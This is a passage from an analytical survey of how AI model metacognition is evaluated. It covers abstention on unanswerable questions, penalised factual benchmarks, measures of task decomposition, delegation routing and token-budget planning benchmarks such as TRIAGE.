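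Liu and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using the models' internal activations. The classifiers improved as the reasoning went on, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the runs that had reached the limit, the model would have said "I don't know" at one of these points.

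The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the models recognise unsolvable problems but fail to act on that recognition. A classifier can find information in the activations that the model never uses. Interrupting a long run many times gives the model many chances to answer "I don't know", and its answer may change between interruptions. In a further test, the models could often explain the flaw in a problem, but the researchers had asked them why it was unanswerable, which revealed that it had a flaw.

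A better argument is that the signal was useful. Liu and colleagues used it to detect problems that were likely unsolvable and prompt the model to abstain. The weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one point. The best model's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78%, and its accuracy fell by less than two points.

A model's written reasoning can provide a similar signal. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 102 phrases typical of reasoning about unanswerable problems, such as "impossible to determine". Their method stops the model when these phrases appear more often than they normally do on solvable problems. It requires the reasoning to be visible but doesn't need access to the activations.

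If the models' uncertainty is usable, training with a different reward should teach them to act on it. Tsvilodub and colleagues retrained several small models with a reward that penalises continued reasoning after the model has established whether information is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the chains of reasoning became 44% shorter.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, did something similar for problems that have an answer but may be too hard for the model. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" a value *r* in between. Under this reward, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *r*. This is the same rule as before with a penalty of *r*/(1 − *r*), so an *r* of 0.8 is equivalent to a penalty of 4. Adding this reward to standard training methods without other changes could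 produce a model that always declined, so they changed the objective so that training still pushed the model to solve problems.

They tested the result on AIME, a set of American math competition problems. With *r* at 0.8 and a prompt to avoid guessing, the share of problems the model got wrong fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share it got right fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model still answered too often, because it should have answered only when it was at least 80% sure. Standard training had produced at most 20.9% right answers, so the cautious model got at most 17.8% of the problems right, or two-thirds of those it answered. The result suggests that the harm to abstention comes from what developers reward and that reasoning need not cause it.

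### Factual tests that penalise wrong answers

The clearest recent scores come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health, business and software. The testing company Artificial Analysis subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right answer gains (a penalty of 1), so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model got wrong, answered only partly or declined.

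In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the leader had 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, and Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The other figures in this table are calculated from these and rounded.

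| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 93% | 76% |

Fable gets more questions right, but a user can rely much more on an answer from Carbon. Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. Fable would lead if a wrong answer cost less than about half of what a right one earns. If a wrong answer cost three times as much as a right one earns, Carbon would score 45 and Fable only 2, barely more than a model that declined everything. (Both might decline more often if they knew about the higher penalty.)

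The hallucination rate is misleading by itself, because a model can lower it by declining to answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it can't have got more than about half of the questions right, since it isn't among the top three on net score. On the previous version of the test, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything.

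A lower hallucination rate doesn't always mean more reliable answers either. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, against 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. (It describes the rate as a share of all answers, but Gemini's right and wrong answers would then add up to 142%.) Claude declined far more often, but this only made up for its weaker knowledge, and about 57% of each model's definite answers were right.

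A model can also raise its net score without getting better at declining. On the earlier version of the test, Fable 5.1 scored 43 with an accuracy of 67%, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. With Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 88%, it would still have scored 38, so about 25 of the 30 points between the two models come from Fable's greater knowledge. Google's models did improve at declining, with the hallucination rate falling from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

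Carbon's low rate shows that it now declines much more often, but not that it declines the right questions. To find out, Artificial Analysis would have to make it answer the questions it declined. If it got more than half of them right, it would be declining too often for a penalty of 1. If it got nearly all of them wrong, it would be good at identifying questions it can't answer.

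## How is task decomposition measured apart from solving the parts?

A decomposition has no single right answer to compare it with, whereas an evaluator can compare a forecast with what happened and can test whether a model would have got a declined question wrong. For example, a model asked to build an online shop could split the work into a database, a payment system and a set of pages, or it could build one complete feature after another. Both plans can produce a working shop, and which is better depends partly on who will do the parts.

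The quality of the finished work doesn't show how well a model decomposes tasks, because a model that plans badly but is good at its subtasks may do as well overall as one that plans well but is bad at them.

### When splitting pays

Suppose a model solves a task directly with probability 0.3. It can also split the task into five steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability *s*, the whole task succeeds with probability *s*⁵. Splitting the task therefore helps only if *s* is above the fifth root of 0.3, or about 0.79. At 0.9 per step, the probability of success is 0.59, almost double the direct rate, but at 0.75 it is only 0.24, so the model would do better to attempt the task directly.

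For a direct success rate of *p* and a split into *n* steps, splitting raises the chance of success only if

*s* > *p*^(1/*n*)

A stronger model that solves the same task directly 80% of the time would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time. So the same plan can be good for one model and bad for another.

Small errors in a model's estimates of its own success also grow over a multi-step plan. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on each of five independent steps, and the real chance is 75%. Its estimate for the whole plan would then be 59%, which is 35 points above the real chance of 24%, though each step's estimate was only 15 points too high.

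Costs can make splitting a task the worse choice even when it nearly doubles the success rate. Suppose that success is worth $10, a direct attempt costs $2 and each step costs $1. A direct attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 × 10 − 2 = $1 on average. Five steps that each have a 90% chance of success earn 0.9⁵ × 10 − 5 ≈ $0.90. But if the model detects a failed step and stops there, it takes only 4.1 steps on average and earns about $1.81. The value of splitting a task therefore depends partly on how well the model detects its own failures.

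Steps may also fail together, for example because the model misread the instructions at the start. For given success rates on the steps, this makes the whole task more likely to succeed, because the failures fall in fewer runs. If the five steps at 0.9 always failed together, the task would succeed 90% of the time, but multiplying their separately measured success rates would give 59%. Multiplying is exact if each step's rate counts only the runs in which all the earlier steps succeeded. But shared failures make retries less useful. If failures were independent, retrying each failed step once would raise the success rate from 59% to 95%, but a retry wouldn't help a model that misread the instructions the same way again.

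### Matching a reference plan

One way to score a plan without carrying it out is to compare it with an expert's. The expert draws a graph in which each node is a subtask and each arrow shows that one subtask needs the result of another. The score is the share of the expert's nodes and arrows that also appear in the model's plan. This method takes few resources, but it gives lower scores to valid plans that the expert didn't think of. The expert's graph is also the same for every model, so it doesn't account for differences in what each model can do in one step.

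*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, August 2026) shows how misleading agreement with a reference can be. Its experiment used two small models that write programs together. A planner takes an input and the desired output and proposes an intermediate result. A solver then writes a short piece of code to produce that result, and the process repeats.

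In one of their examples, the program has to turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive ones and doubles them, so the first reference subgoal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A planner trained to imitate reference subgoals proposed [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. This matches the reference in three of five places, but no operation available to the solver can produce it, because it would turn one of the input's two 1s into 0 and the other into −1.

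They trained a second planner partly on the reference subgoals and partly on how likely the solver was to write the reference code after seeing the planner's proposal. Both planners worked with the same solver, whose training they had frozen. On one set of list-processing tasks, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test tasks each, the results were:

| | Planner trained on the reference only | Planner also trained on the solver |
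|---|---|---|
| Subgoals identical to the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Steps where the solver wrote the reference code | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Tasks solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| Tasks solved, longer programs | 33.3% | 40.7% |

A benchmark that scored agreement with the reference plan would have ranked the worse planner far ahead. A second set of list tasks showed the same pattern. Both planners solved 94.1% of a set of text-processing tasks whose steps have a fixed order, which suggests that scoring against a reference plan is safer when there are few ways to split the task.

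Zenkner and colleagues conclude that the quality of a decomposition depends on the solver as well as the task. Their figures support this, but they also show that the second planner's subgoals were often not decompositions in the ordinary sense. In at least 55% of steps (87.2% minus 31.7%), its subgoal differed from the reference, but the solver still wrote the reference code, which produces the reference subgoal and not the result the planner asked for. The planner had learned to give hints that worked on this solver. Another solver that took the subgoals literally might do badly with them.

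With the exact reference subgoals, the solver completed 94.7% of the ordinary tasks, far more than with either planner. A perfect copy of the reference would therefore have been the better plan on average, although the second planner did solve about 63 of 2,000 ordinary and longer tasks that the solver failed with the reference. Scoring plans by their agreement with the reference can still mislead, because an imperfect copy can be useless and the score doesn't show how many of the mismatches are harmless.

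The evidence from large language models is thin. Zenkner and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B on 200 tasks, in a single training run. The model solved 69 tasks after training on the solver, and 61 after the same amount of extra training on the reference. The first version solved 13 tasks that the second did not, and the second solved 5 that the first did not. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten.

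### Treewidth as a measure of complexity

For some tasks, an algorithm can find a good split from the structure of the problem. ACONIC, a method from *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), does this for tasks that consist of unknowns and constraints on them. Suppose Alice needs separate meetings with Bob and Charlie. The unknowns are the times and places, and one constraint is that Alice can't attend both meetings at once. If Bob is free only in the afternoon, scheduling Charlie in the afternoon would leave no time for Bob.

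ACONIC draws a graph with a node for each unknown and a line between any two unknowns that share a constraint. It then sorts the unknowns into overlapping groups, called bags, and links the bags in a tree. The sorting has to meet two conditions:

- Every constraint fits inside at least one bag.
- All the bags that contain a given unknown are connected to one another in the tree, without other bags in between.

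The model can then work on one bag at a time, and the partial solutions combine into a solution of the whole problem if they agree on the unknowns they share. The unknowns can usually be sorted into bags in many ways. The problem's treewidth is one less than the smallest possible size of the largest bag.

Suppose five meetings each have one unknown time. If each meeting can clash only with the next one, bags of two are enough and the treewidth is 1. If any meeting can clash with any other, all five have to go in one bag, so the treewidth is 4 and this kind of split doesn't help.

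Zhou and colleagues had models fill in the unknowns step by step on SAT-Bench, a set of logic puzzles told as stories. The model normally saw every constraint, but with ACONIC it saw only those in a bag related to its latest mistake. Success rates rose from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama 3 70B. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, accuracy was 56.1% with ACONIC and 50.7% with Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning.

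An algorithm made these splits, so the gains show that models can use a good split but do not show whether they can find one. Treewidth could help measure that ability. An evaluator could ask a model to divide the problem itself, then compare the size of its largest part with the minimum achievable by any valid split. The score would not depend on whether the model could solve the parts.

Treewidth describes the task and is the same for every model, but models differ in how complex a task they can handle. Zhou and colleagues plotted successes and failures by treewidth and number of bags, and found that Claude succeeded at more complex puzzles than Llama.

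The approach doesn't extend to most work that people give to agents, because requests such as improving a website can't be written out in full as constraints. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that ordinary software can already solve the SAT-Bench puzzles and find the links between database tables.

### Comparing results with and without a split

Evaluators can also measure what decomposition achieves by having a model do the same tasks with and without it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, compared direct answers by GPT-4o-mini with five styles of decomposition. Four of the six approaches show the main pattern:

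- **Direct:** the model gives its answer.
- **Chain of thought:** the model works step by step within one reply.
- **ReAct:** the model takes one step, looks at the result and then chooses the next.
- **Planned graph:** the model first divides the task into a graph of subtasks, then carries out each one in a separate call.

| | Direct | Chain of thought | ReAct | Planned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
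| School maths (GSM8K) | 32.8 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 90.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 17.1 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 83.6 | 86.2 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Stories that include five trivia answers | 46.5 | 49.6 | 61.5 | 64.3 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 60.3 | 63.2 | 53.3 | 65.2 |

The apparent benefit of the planned graph depends heavily on the baseline. In school maths, it scores 58 points higher than direct answers but almost 3 points lower than chain of thought, so most of the gain comes from letting the model write out its working rather than from the plan. The planned graph clearly beats chain of thought only in the trivia stories, where the parts are largely independent.

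It also used about four times as many tokens as the approaches that need only one call. A fair comparison would give both sides the same budget. In the example with five steps, the alternative to the split could be five direct attempts. If these were independent, at least one would succeed 83% of the time, compared with 59% for five steps at 0.9. (This only helps if a test or another check can pick out the successful attempt.)

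A higher score with decomposition may also reflect skill at the subtasks more than skill at planning. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model as planner and as solver, in all nine combinations, on competition maths. A larger solver improved the results much more than a larger planner did. Evaluators comparing planners should therefore give them all the same solver. Work by Zenkner and colleagues suggests that the ranking may still change with a different solver.

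Liu and colleagues used these results to build a system that picks a style of decomposition for each task and switches to a more elaborate one if its confidence in the answer is low. They report that it consistently gave one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost. But the system chooses mainly by type of task, so its success would not show that the model knows its own abilities.

The average gain from decomposition doesn't measure whether a model knows when to split a task. Suppose a model faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. It solves 95% of the easy ones directly, but only 77% if it splits them. For the hard ones, the figures are 30% and 59%. Never splitting gives an overall success rate of 62.5%, always splitting gives 68%, and splitting only the hard tasks gives 77%. A model that always splits therefore gains 5.5 points without judging which tasks to split. To measure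 that judgement, an evaluator would run every task several times both ways, let the model choose whether to split each one, and calculate how much of the remaining nine points it gained.

### Forecasts for the parts and the whole

If a model assigns each subtask a probability of success, an evaluator can score those forecasts with the Brier score or AUROC, as Meta-HCH-Bench does. This comes closer to measuring self-knowledge than the other methods do, because the forecasts are about what the model itself can do.

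But a model can forecast its success on each subtask accurately and still split the task badly. It could divide a maths problem into "read the question", "solve it" and "write down the answer", and give these steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.3 and 0.99. The forecasts could be perfectly accurate, and the easy steps would improve the AUROC, but the hard part is still a single step. The evaluator also can't prepare a check for each subtask in advance, because the model invents its own subtasks.

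Using ready-made combinations avoids this. One of the eight experiments on metacognition in *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) used 112 tasks that each required skills from two of eight domains, such as arithmetic and factual knowledge, with four tasks for each of the 28 possible pairs. Sixteen models rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they would answer each task correctly.

Wang scored them with the Compositional Calibration Error:

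CCE = (1/*N*) Σ ( |*p*₁₂ − *a*₁₂| − |*p*₁ − *a*₁| )

*N* is the number of tasks, *p*₁₂ is the model's forecast for the combined task and *a*₁₂ is its actual result. *p*₁ and *a*₁ are the forecast and result for the main domain alone. The score is the forecast error on the combined task minus the forecast error on the main domain. If a model forecasts 80% on a combined task and fails, its error on that task is 0.8. If it forecasts 70% for arithmetic, the main domain, and gets 60% right, its error there is 0.1, and the task adds 0.7 to the sum.

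Scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.758, and Wang concludes that all the models fail to predict their own performance on combined tasks. In an earlier version with about 25 tasks and 15 models, scores ranged from 0.500 to 0.943.

The formula has a serious flaw if, as seems likely, each combined task is scored 1 or 0 while the result for a single domain is an average over many questions. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each combined task, and correctly forecasts 50%, is off by 0.5 whether it succeeds or fails. Even if it also forecasts its single-domain accuracy perfectly, it scores 0.5, within the range that Wang treats as failure. A model with the same results that always forecast 90% on the combined tasks would be off by 0.1 on half of them and by 0.9 on the other half, so it would also score 0.5. The score therefore doesn't distinguish an accurate forecast from an inflated one when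 a model solves half the tasks.

The average forecasts are better evidence. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none solved as many as 54% of the combined tasks, so all were overconfident by at least 19 points. MIRROR also found large calibration errors on questions from single domains, up to 0.526 for the worst model when it bet on its answers, so the overconfidence may not come from combining skills.

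MIRROR is a preprint by one independent researcher. Language models wrote the questions, and Wang kept those on which at least two of three models agreed about the answer. A check by hand of 50 items from this experiment found no errors in the scoring, which is reassuring but covers only a small sample. The paper prints individual scores for 12 of the 16 models, and one of those completed only 61 tasks. (Another MIRROR experiment tests whether models act on what they know about themselves.)

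A simpler test would compare the model's forecasts with one another. If a model gives itself an 80% chance on the first part of a task and 70% on the second, its forecast for getting both right should be between 50% and 70%, however the parts are related. If the parts are independent, it should be 56%. A forecast of 75% for the whole task would be inconsistent, and the evaluator could tell without knowing whether the model solved anything. Consistent forecasts can still all be too high, so the evaluator should also compare them with results.

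### Comparing delegation with the best choice

A model that has split a task may be able to give the parts to other models. In *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 11 models from seven companies worked on three existing sets of tasks: general research questions (GAIA), customer service (τ-bench) and sequences of software commands (BFCL). At any point, a model could write out a subtask and send it to one of the other ten. Each model did all 425 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs.

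In the "blind" condition, the model was given only the names of the other models. In three conditions, its instructions described their strengths and weaknesses. In the last, it could look up descriptions that gave each model's success rates on a separate set of trial tasks.

Gao and colleagues counted a delegation as correctly routed if it went to the model with the best trial record for the skill involved. Random choice would be right about 10% of the time.

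| | Delegations scored | Correctly routed |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Curated descriptions in the instructions | 227 | 7.5% |
| Trial statistics in the instructions | 250 | 20.8% |
| Descriptions by two language models in the instructions | 233 | 15.5% |
| Trial statistics on request | 122 | 29.5% |

When the models could look up statistics, correct routing rose from 14.2% to 29.5%, but the average quality of the finished work hardly changed. On GAIA, for example, they solved 40.7% of the tasks in the blind condition and 40.8% with the statistics. Gao and colleagues take this as a reason to measure routing separately, because scoring only the finished work would not have shown the difference.

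The percentages correspond to only about 48 correctly routed delegations in the blind condition and 36 with statistics on request. The improvement came entirely from a fall in wrongly routed delegations, from about 291 to 86. With so few delegations in 4,675 runs per condition, better routing could barely have affected the average result.

It is also unclear whether the statistics caused the improvement. In every condition except the blind one, the instructions also told models when to delegate and when not to, which could explain much of the fall. The comparison between the two conditions with trial statistics is better controlled, because they differed only in whether the instructions also described each model. Here, too, models correctly routed fewer delegations with statistics on request (36 against 52).

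"Correct" is also a rough label, because a program assigned each delegation to one of seven skills using simple rules based on details such as the names of the tools the model had been using. In the four conditions with descriptions, 83% of the scored delegations fell into the default skill, which covered any tool the rules didn't recognise. For most delegations, the score therefore measures only whether the model picked the delegate with the best record in that catch-all category.

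Gao and colleagues also estimated how much better the models could have done. For each task in the blind condition, they assumed that the model handed the whole task to whichever model had the best trial record for the main skill, and that the chosen model succeeded at its trial rate.

| | Actual | Estimated ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 27 points |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15 points |
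| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31 points |

The hypothetical alternative behind these gaps of 15 to 31 points doesn't involve splitting the task, so the gaps don't measure a failure to decompose. Much of the gap is the difference between weak and strong models. MiniMax-M2.5, for instance, solved 17% of the GAIA tasks, and its estimated ceiling was 80%.

The ceiling may be too high because it relies on the best of several noisy records. If 11 models all had a true success rate of 70% and each did 11 trial tasks, the best record would average about 90%. Some of the actual records are that short, including Claude Opus 4.7's record for following company policy, which comes from 11 trials.

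The ceiling may also be too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 93% on GAIA by itself, well above the average ceiling of 67.5%. If it did as well on tasks that other models passed to it, sending it every task would beat the ceiling. Gao and colleagues add that the ceiling would be higher still if each step could use a different model. The figures are best read as a rough sign that the models could have used one another better.

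A perfect routing score would show that a model knows what the others are good at, but not whether it was right to delegate, since a model that could easily have done the subtask itself gets the same credit as one that would have failed. To test self-knowledge, an evaluator would need to measure how often each model succeeds at the subtask alone, how often the others do, and what each attempt costs. Delegating is right when the expected gain in success is worth more than the extra cost.

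## How can choosing, splitting and stopping be scored under a budget?

When an agent attempts a task, splits it or keeps working on it, it uses tokens, money or time that it could have spent on something else. Suppose an agent has 30 software bugs to fix and can afford to work on about half of them. Knowing that it could fix one bug isn't enough to justify trying, because the same money might fix two others. To choose well, the agent has to compare the costs and chances of success of all the tasks.

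Two benchmarks from 2026 score such decisions. In TRIAGE, the source of the test with unanswerable questions described earlier, a model decides in advance how to allocate a fixed number of tokens across about 30 problems. In Meta-HCH-Bench, a model loses points for every second it works on a problem, so it has to judge when further work would lose more points than it gains.

### How TRIAGE scores a plan

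Al Nazi and Roy Dipta first had each model attempt every problem once, in a separate session. They recorded whether the answer was right and how many output tokens the model used. They then sorted the problems into pools, usually of 30, and set each pool's budget at a fraction of the tokens the model had used on all its problems. Most of their results use a budget of one half.

In the planning stage, the model sees the budget and all the problems in a pool, but not its own record. It lists the problems it would attempt, in order, and allocates a number of tokens to each. The researchers look up each planned problem in the record and work out what the plan would have scored, without running it. Every right answer is worth one point, because extra points for difficult problems would reveal which ones are difficult. However, this means the test can't show whether a model would take a sensible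 risk on a hard problem with a large reward.

Each plan gets two scores:

- With **advisory** allocations, a problem uses up the number of tokens in the record, whatever the model allocated to it. Scoring stops at the first problem that costs more than the remaining budget.
- With **binding** allocations, a problem uses up exactly what the model allocated. It earns a point only if the recorded answer was right and the allocation was at least as large as the recorded cost.

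The number of points depends on the pool's difficulty and the budget's size, so the researchers compare it with two references. One is an oracle, a hypothetical planner with access to the whole record that picks the best set of problems that fits the budget. The other is the average result of 1,000 random orderings of the pool, with advisory allocations.

Efficiency = (plan − random) / (oracle − random)

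An efficiency of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random order, and a negative score is worse than random order.

Suppose a pool has four problems, which took the model 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens. It solved all of them except the second. The model used 1,500 tokens in total, and the budget is set at half of that, 750. The oracle attempts the first and third problems, which take 500 tokens together, and earns 2 points. It can't attempt the fourth because that problem alone exceeds the budget.

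In a random order, scoring always stops at the fourth problem, because it costs more than the whole budget. The first and third problems each have an even chance of coming before it, so random order earns 1 point on average. Efficiency is then simply the number of points minus 1:

| Plan, with tokens allocated | Advisory efficiency | Binding efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 (120), 2 (220), 3 (410) | 1 | 1 |
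| Problem 1 (250), 2 (250), 3 (250) | 1 | 0 |
| Problem 1 (80), 2 (150), 3 (300) | 1 | −1 |
| Problem 4 (750) | −1 | −1 |

The first three plans list the same problems in the same order, so they have the same advisory score. Their binding scores differ because allocating slightly too few tokens to a problem loses the whole point for that problem, while allocating too many only leaves fewer tokens for later problems.

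All three plans also include the second problem, which the model fails, but they still get full marks with advisory allocations because the budget happened to have room for it. Adding a problem to the end of a plan can never lower the advisory score, so this score rewards a good order but gives no credit for leaving a problem out.

### What the plans earned

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The 1,299 problems came from the AIME maths competition, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in other fields).

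With advisory allocations, mean efficiency was 0.10 and the plans earned about half of what the oracle earned. With binding allocations, mean efficiency was −0.60 and the plans earned about an eighth of what the oracle earned. Advisory scores were higher than binding scores in 118 of the 120 combinations of configuration and problem source, and the gap hardly changed when the models planned again (0.71, 0.72 and 0.68 in three runs). The ranking of the configurations was less stable. From one run to another, about 90% of pairs of configurations kept the same order on the binding score and about 79% on the advisory score.

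An average of 0.10 hides large differences, as these advisory scores from one planning run with half the budget show:

| | Science, standard | Science, extended | Coding, standard | Coding, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.37 | −0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
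| GPT-5 Mini | −0.19 | 0.21 | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

GLM 5.1 did far better than random order on both kinds of problem and came close to the oracle on coding. But no configuration was best on all four sources in any run.

Extended reasoning usually raised the models' accuracy, but its effect on planning depended on the subject. In this run, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested ten models with and without extended reasoning. With it, nine planned better on science and seven planned worse on coding. The comparison is inexact because each mode has its own record, and therefore its own costs, budget and oracle. A model using extended reasoning also has to predict how long that reasoning will be.

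Larger models were not always better planners either. Among the Qwen 3.5 models that use all their parameters for every token, planning without extended reasoning and with advisory allocations improved with size from 4 to 27 billion parameters on all four sources. The Qwen 2.5 models did not improve steadily with size.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also tried a budget equal to the full recorded cost of the pool. With advisory allocations, this budget covers every problem in any order, so a model that listed all of them would match the oracle. The plans still missed 29% of the points on average, and they could lose points only by leaving out problems that the model had solved. This is surprising because models often overestimate their chance of success when they forecast it directly. The instruction to keep the total allocation within the budget may have led some models to drop problems. Others may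 have written short lists because empty plans were allowed. With half the budget, 76 of the 1,224 readable plans were empty.

These results cover only smaller or older models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The averages weight the four sources equally, although AIME supplies only two pools and Humanity's Last Exam supplies 30, so a few badly ordered maths problems can noticeably change a model's overall score.

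### Why binding allocations cost so much

The models allocated far too few tokens. In the plans with half the budget, 80% of the listed problems received less than their recorded token use, typically about a quarter of it. The budget limit explains only part of this shortfall. The plans listed about 69% of the problems, so a budget of half the total token use could have given each listed problem about 72% of the average. Bai and colleagues found the same tendency in software repairs.

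To find out how much damage the allocations did, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each plan's problems, order and total budget, and replaced only the allocations:

| Allocation | Mean efficiency |
|---|---|
| The model's own | −0.57 |
| Equal shares of the budget | −0.13 |
| Recorded cost plus 20% | 0.12 |
| Advisory, for comparison | 0.21 |

Dividing the budget equally recovers 57% of the gap between binding and advisory scores. The models' own allocations were therefore worse than a rule that requires no knowledge of the problems or the model.

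A model can order problems well and still allocate its budget badly. On coding problems, Kimi K2.5 without extended reasoning had an advisory efficiency of 0.77 and a binding efficiency of −0.94. It ordered the problems well but was very bad at estimating how much of the budget each would use. A developer could use such a model to rank the problems and have a separate program set the limits.

The researchers then built new pools for ten configurations, using only problems that each had already solved, so whether a model could solve a problem was no longer in question. They asked for new plans, and binding efficiency was still below zero in 66 of 71 pools. With advisory allocations, median efficiency was 0.21. All the remaining skill in these plans comes from putting problems that use less of the budget first. The models ordered pairs of problems this way 61.5% of the time, compared with 50%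 for guessing.

The median binding score in these pools was −1.69, compared with −0.92 in the ordinary pools for the same configurations. It would be a mistake to conclude that the models allocated tokens worse when every problem was solvable. A plan that earns nothing has an efficiency of

−random / (oracle − random)

In the example with four problems, this floor is −1. If random order earned 1.5 points instead, a plan that earned nothing would have an efficiency of −3. The floor depends on how close random order comes to the oracle, so it differs between pools and falls as the budget grows. On coding problems, 13 of the 30 configurations have binding scores between −0.92 and −0.97 with half the budget. These scores are probably at or near the floor, and if so, the differences between them mean very little.

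The figure of −0.60 also needs caution as evidence that the plans were much worse than random ones, because the random orderings always use advisory allocations, which don't require predicting how much of the budget each task will use. A random planner that also had to guess its allocations would score below 0, possibly far below. The comparison with equal shares is fairer because both sides follow the same rule.

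### How fair is the oracle?

The oracle knows which problems the model solved on one particular attempt, which depends partly on luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten equally costly problems and has the budget to attempt five. A planner with perfect self-knowledge has no reason to prefer one problem over another, so it earns 2.5 points on average, the same as choosing in random order. The oracle sees which attempts succeeded and earns about 4.4. The planner's efficiency is therefore 0, despite its perfect self-knowledge.

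Real models are more consistent than this. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta repeated the initial attempts, all three attempts gave the same result on 83% of problems. The other 17% still prevent any planner that can't predict chance outcomes from reaching a perfect score. Costs were steadier, typically varying by 13% for a given problem, so chance can't explain allocations that were too small by a factor of four. A better oracle would use each problem's success rate over many attempts to choose the plan with the highest expected score.

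The researchers' limit on the length of initial attempts creates a second difficulty. Without extended reasoning, most models could write at most 4,096 tokens per problem, or 8,192 for coding. An attempt that reached the limit may be recorded as a failure that used 4,096 tokens, even if the model would have solved the problem with 6,000. The planning instructions don't mention the limit, so a model that correctly expected to solve the problem would then lose points for including it in its plan.

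One of their experiments suggests that this matters. They asked three models to retry the problems in their plans, telling each model how many tokens it had allocated. GLM 5.1's accuracy on its AIME problems rose from 10% to 61%. Across all four sources, its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 17.1%, Kimi K2.5's from 8.4% to 13.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 14.3% to 16.2%. The new instruction, the fresh attempt and any difference in the limit could all have contributed, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Still, GLM's original 10% on the AIME problems is a doubtful guide to what it can do.

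The same experiment tested whether models could keep to their own allocations. GLM stayed within its allocation on 16% of problems, Gemini on 37% and Kimi on 6%. These low rates mean that a hard cut-off would have interrupted most of their attempts. They also suggest that the binding score was not too harsh, as it might have been if the models had shortened their answers to fit the limit.

### When is more work worth its cost?

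TRIAGE settles every decision before the work begins. An agent that can see its own progress has to choose again after each step, and the usual standard for that choice is the value of further computation:

value of continuing = expected improvement − cost of the extra work

The agent should continue while the expected gain from another round of work is greater than the points deducted for it. Suppose the agent has a draft worth 80 points, and another round deducts 2 points. If the round has a 50% chance of adding 6 points and otherwise adds nothing, its net value is 3 − 2 = 1, so the agent should continue. If the chance is only 20%, the net value is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the agent should stop.

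The standard is based on what the agent could expect at the time, not on what happened. In the second case, one extra round in five would still have produced a net gain of 4 points. An evaluator who saw only such a round would wrongly count stopping as a mistake.

An agent that considers only the next round can also stop too early. For example, an agent might spend one round writing a search program, which improves nothing by itself, and gain 8 points by running it in the next. If each round carries a 2-point deduction, the first round alone scores −2, but the two together score 4.

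How long a model works is a poor substitute for this standard. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared how people and reasoning models respond to difficulty. Across different problems, both show the same relationship between effort and difficulty. But when the problem is held fixed, people tend to give up, while reasoning models tend to keep going. A long chain of reasoning therefore shows that the model treated the problem as hard, but not that the extra reasoning was worthwhile.

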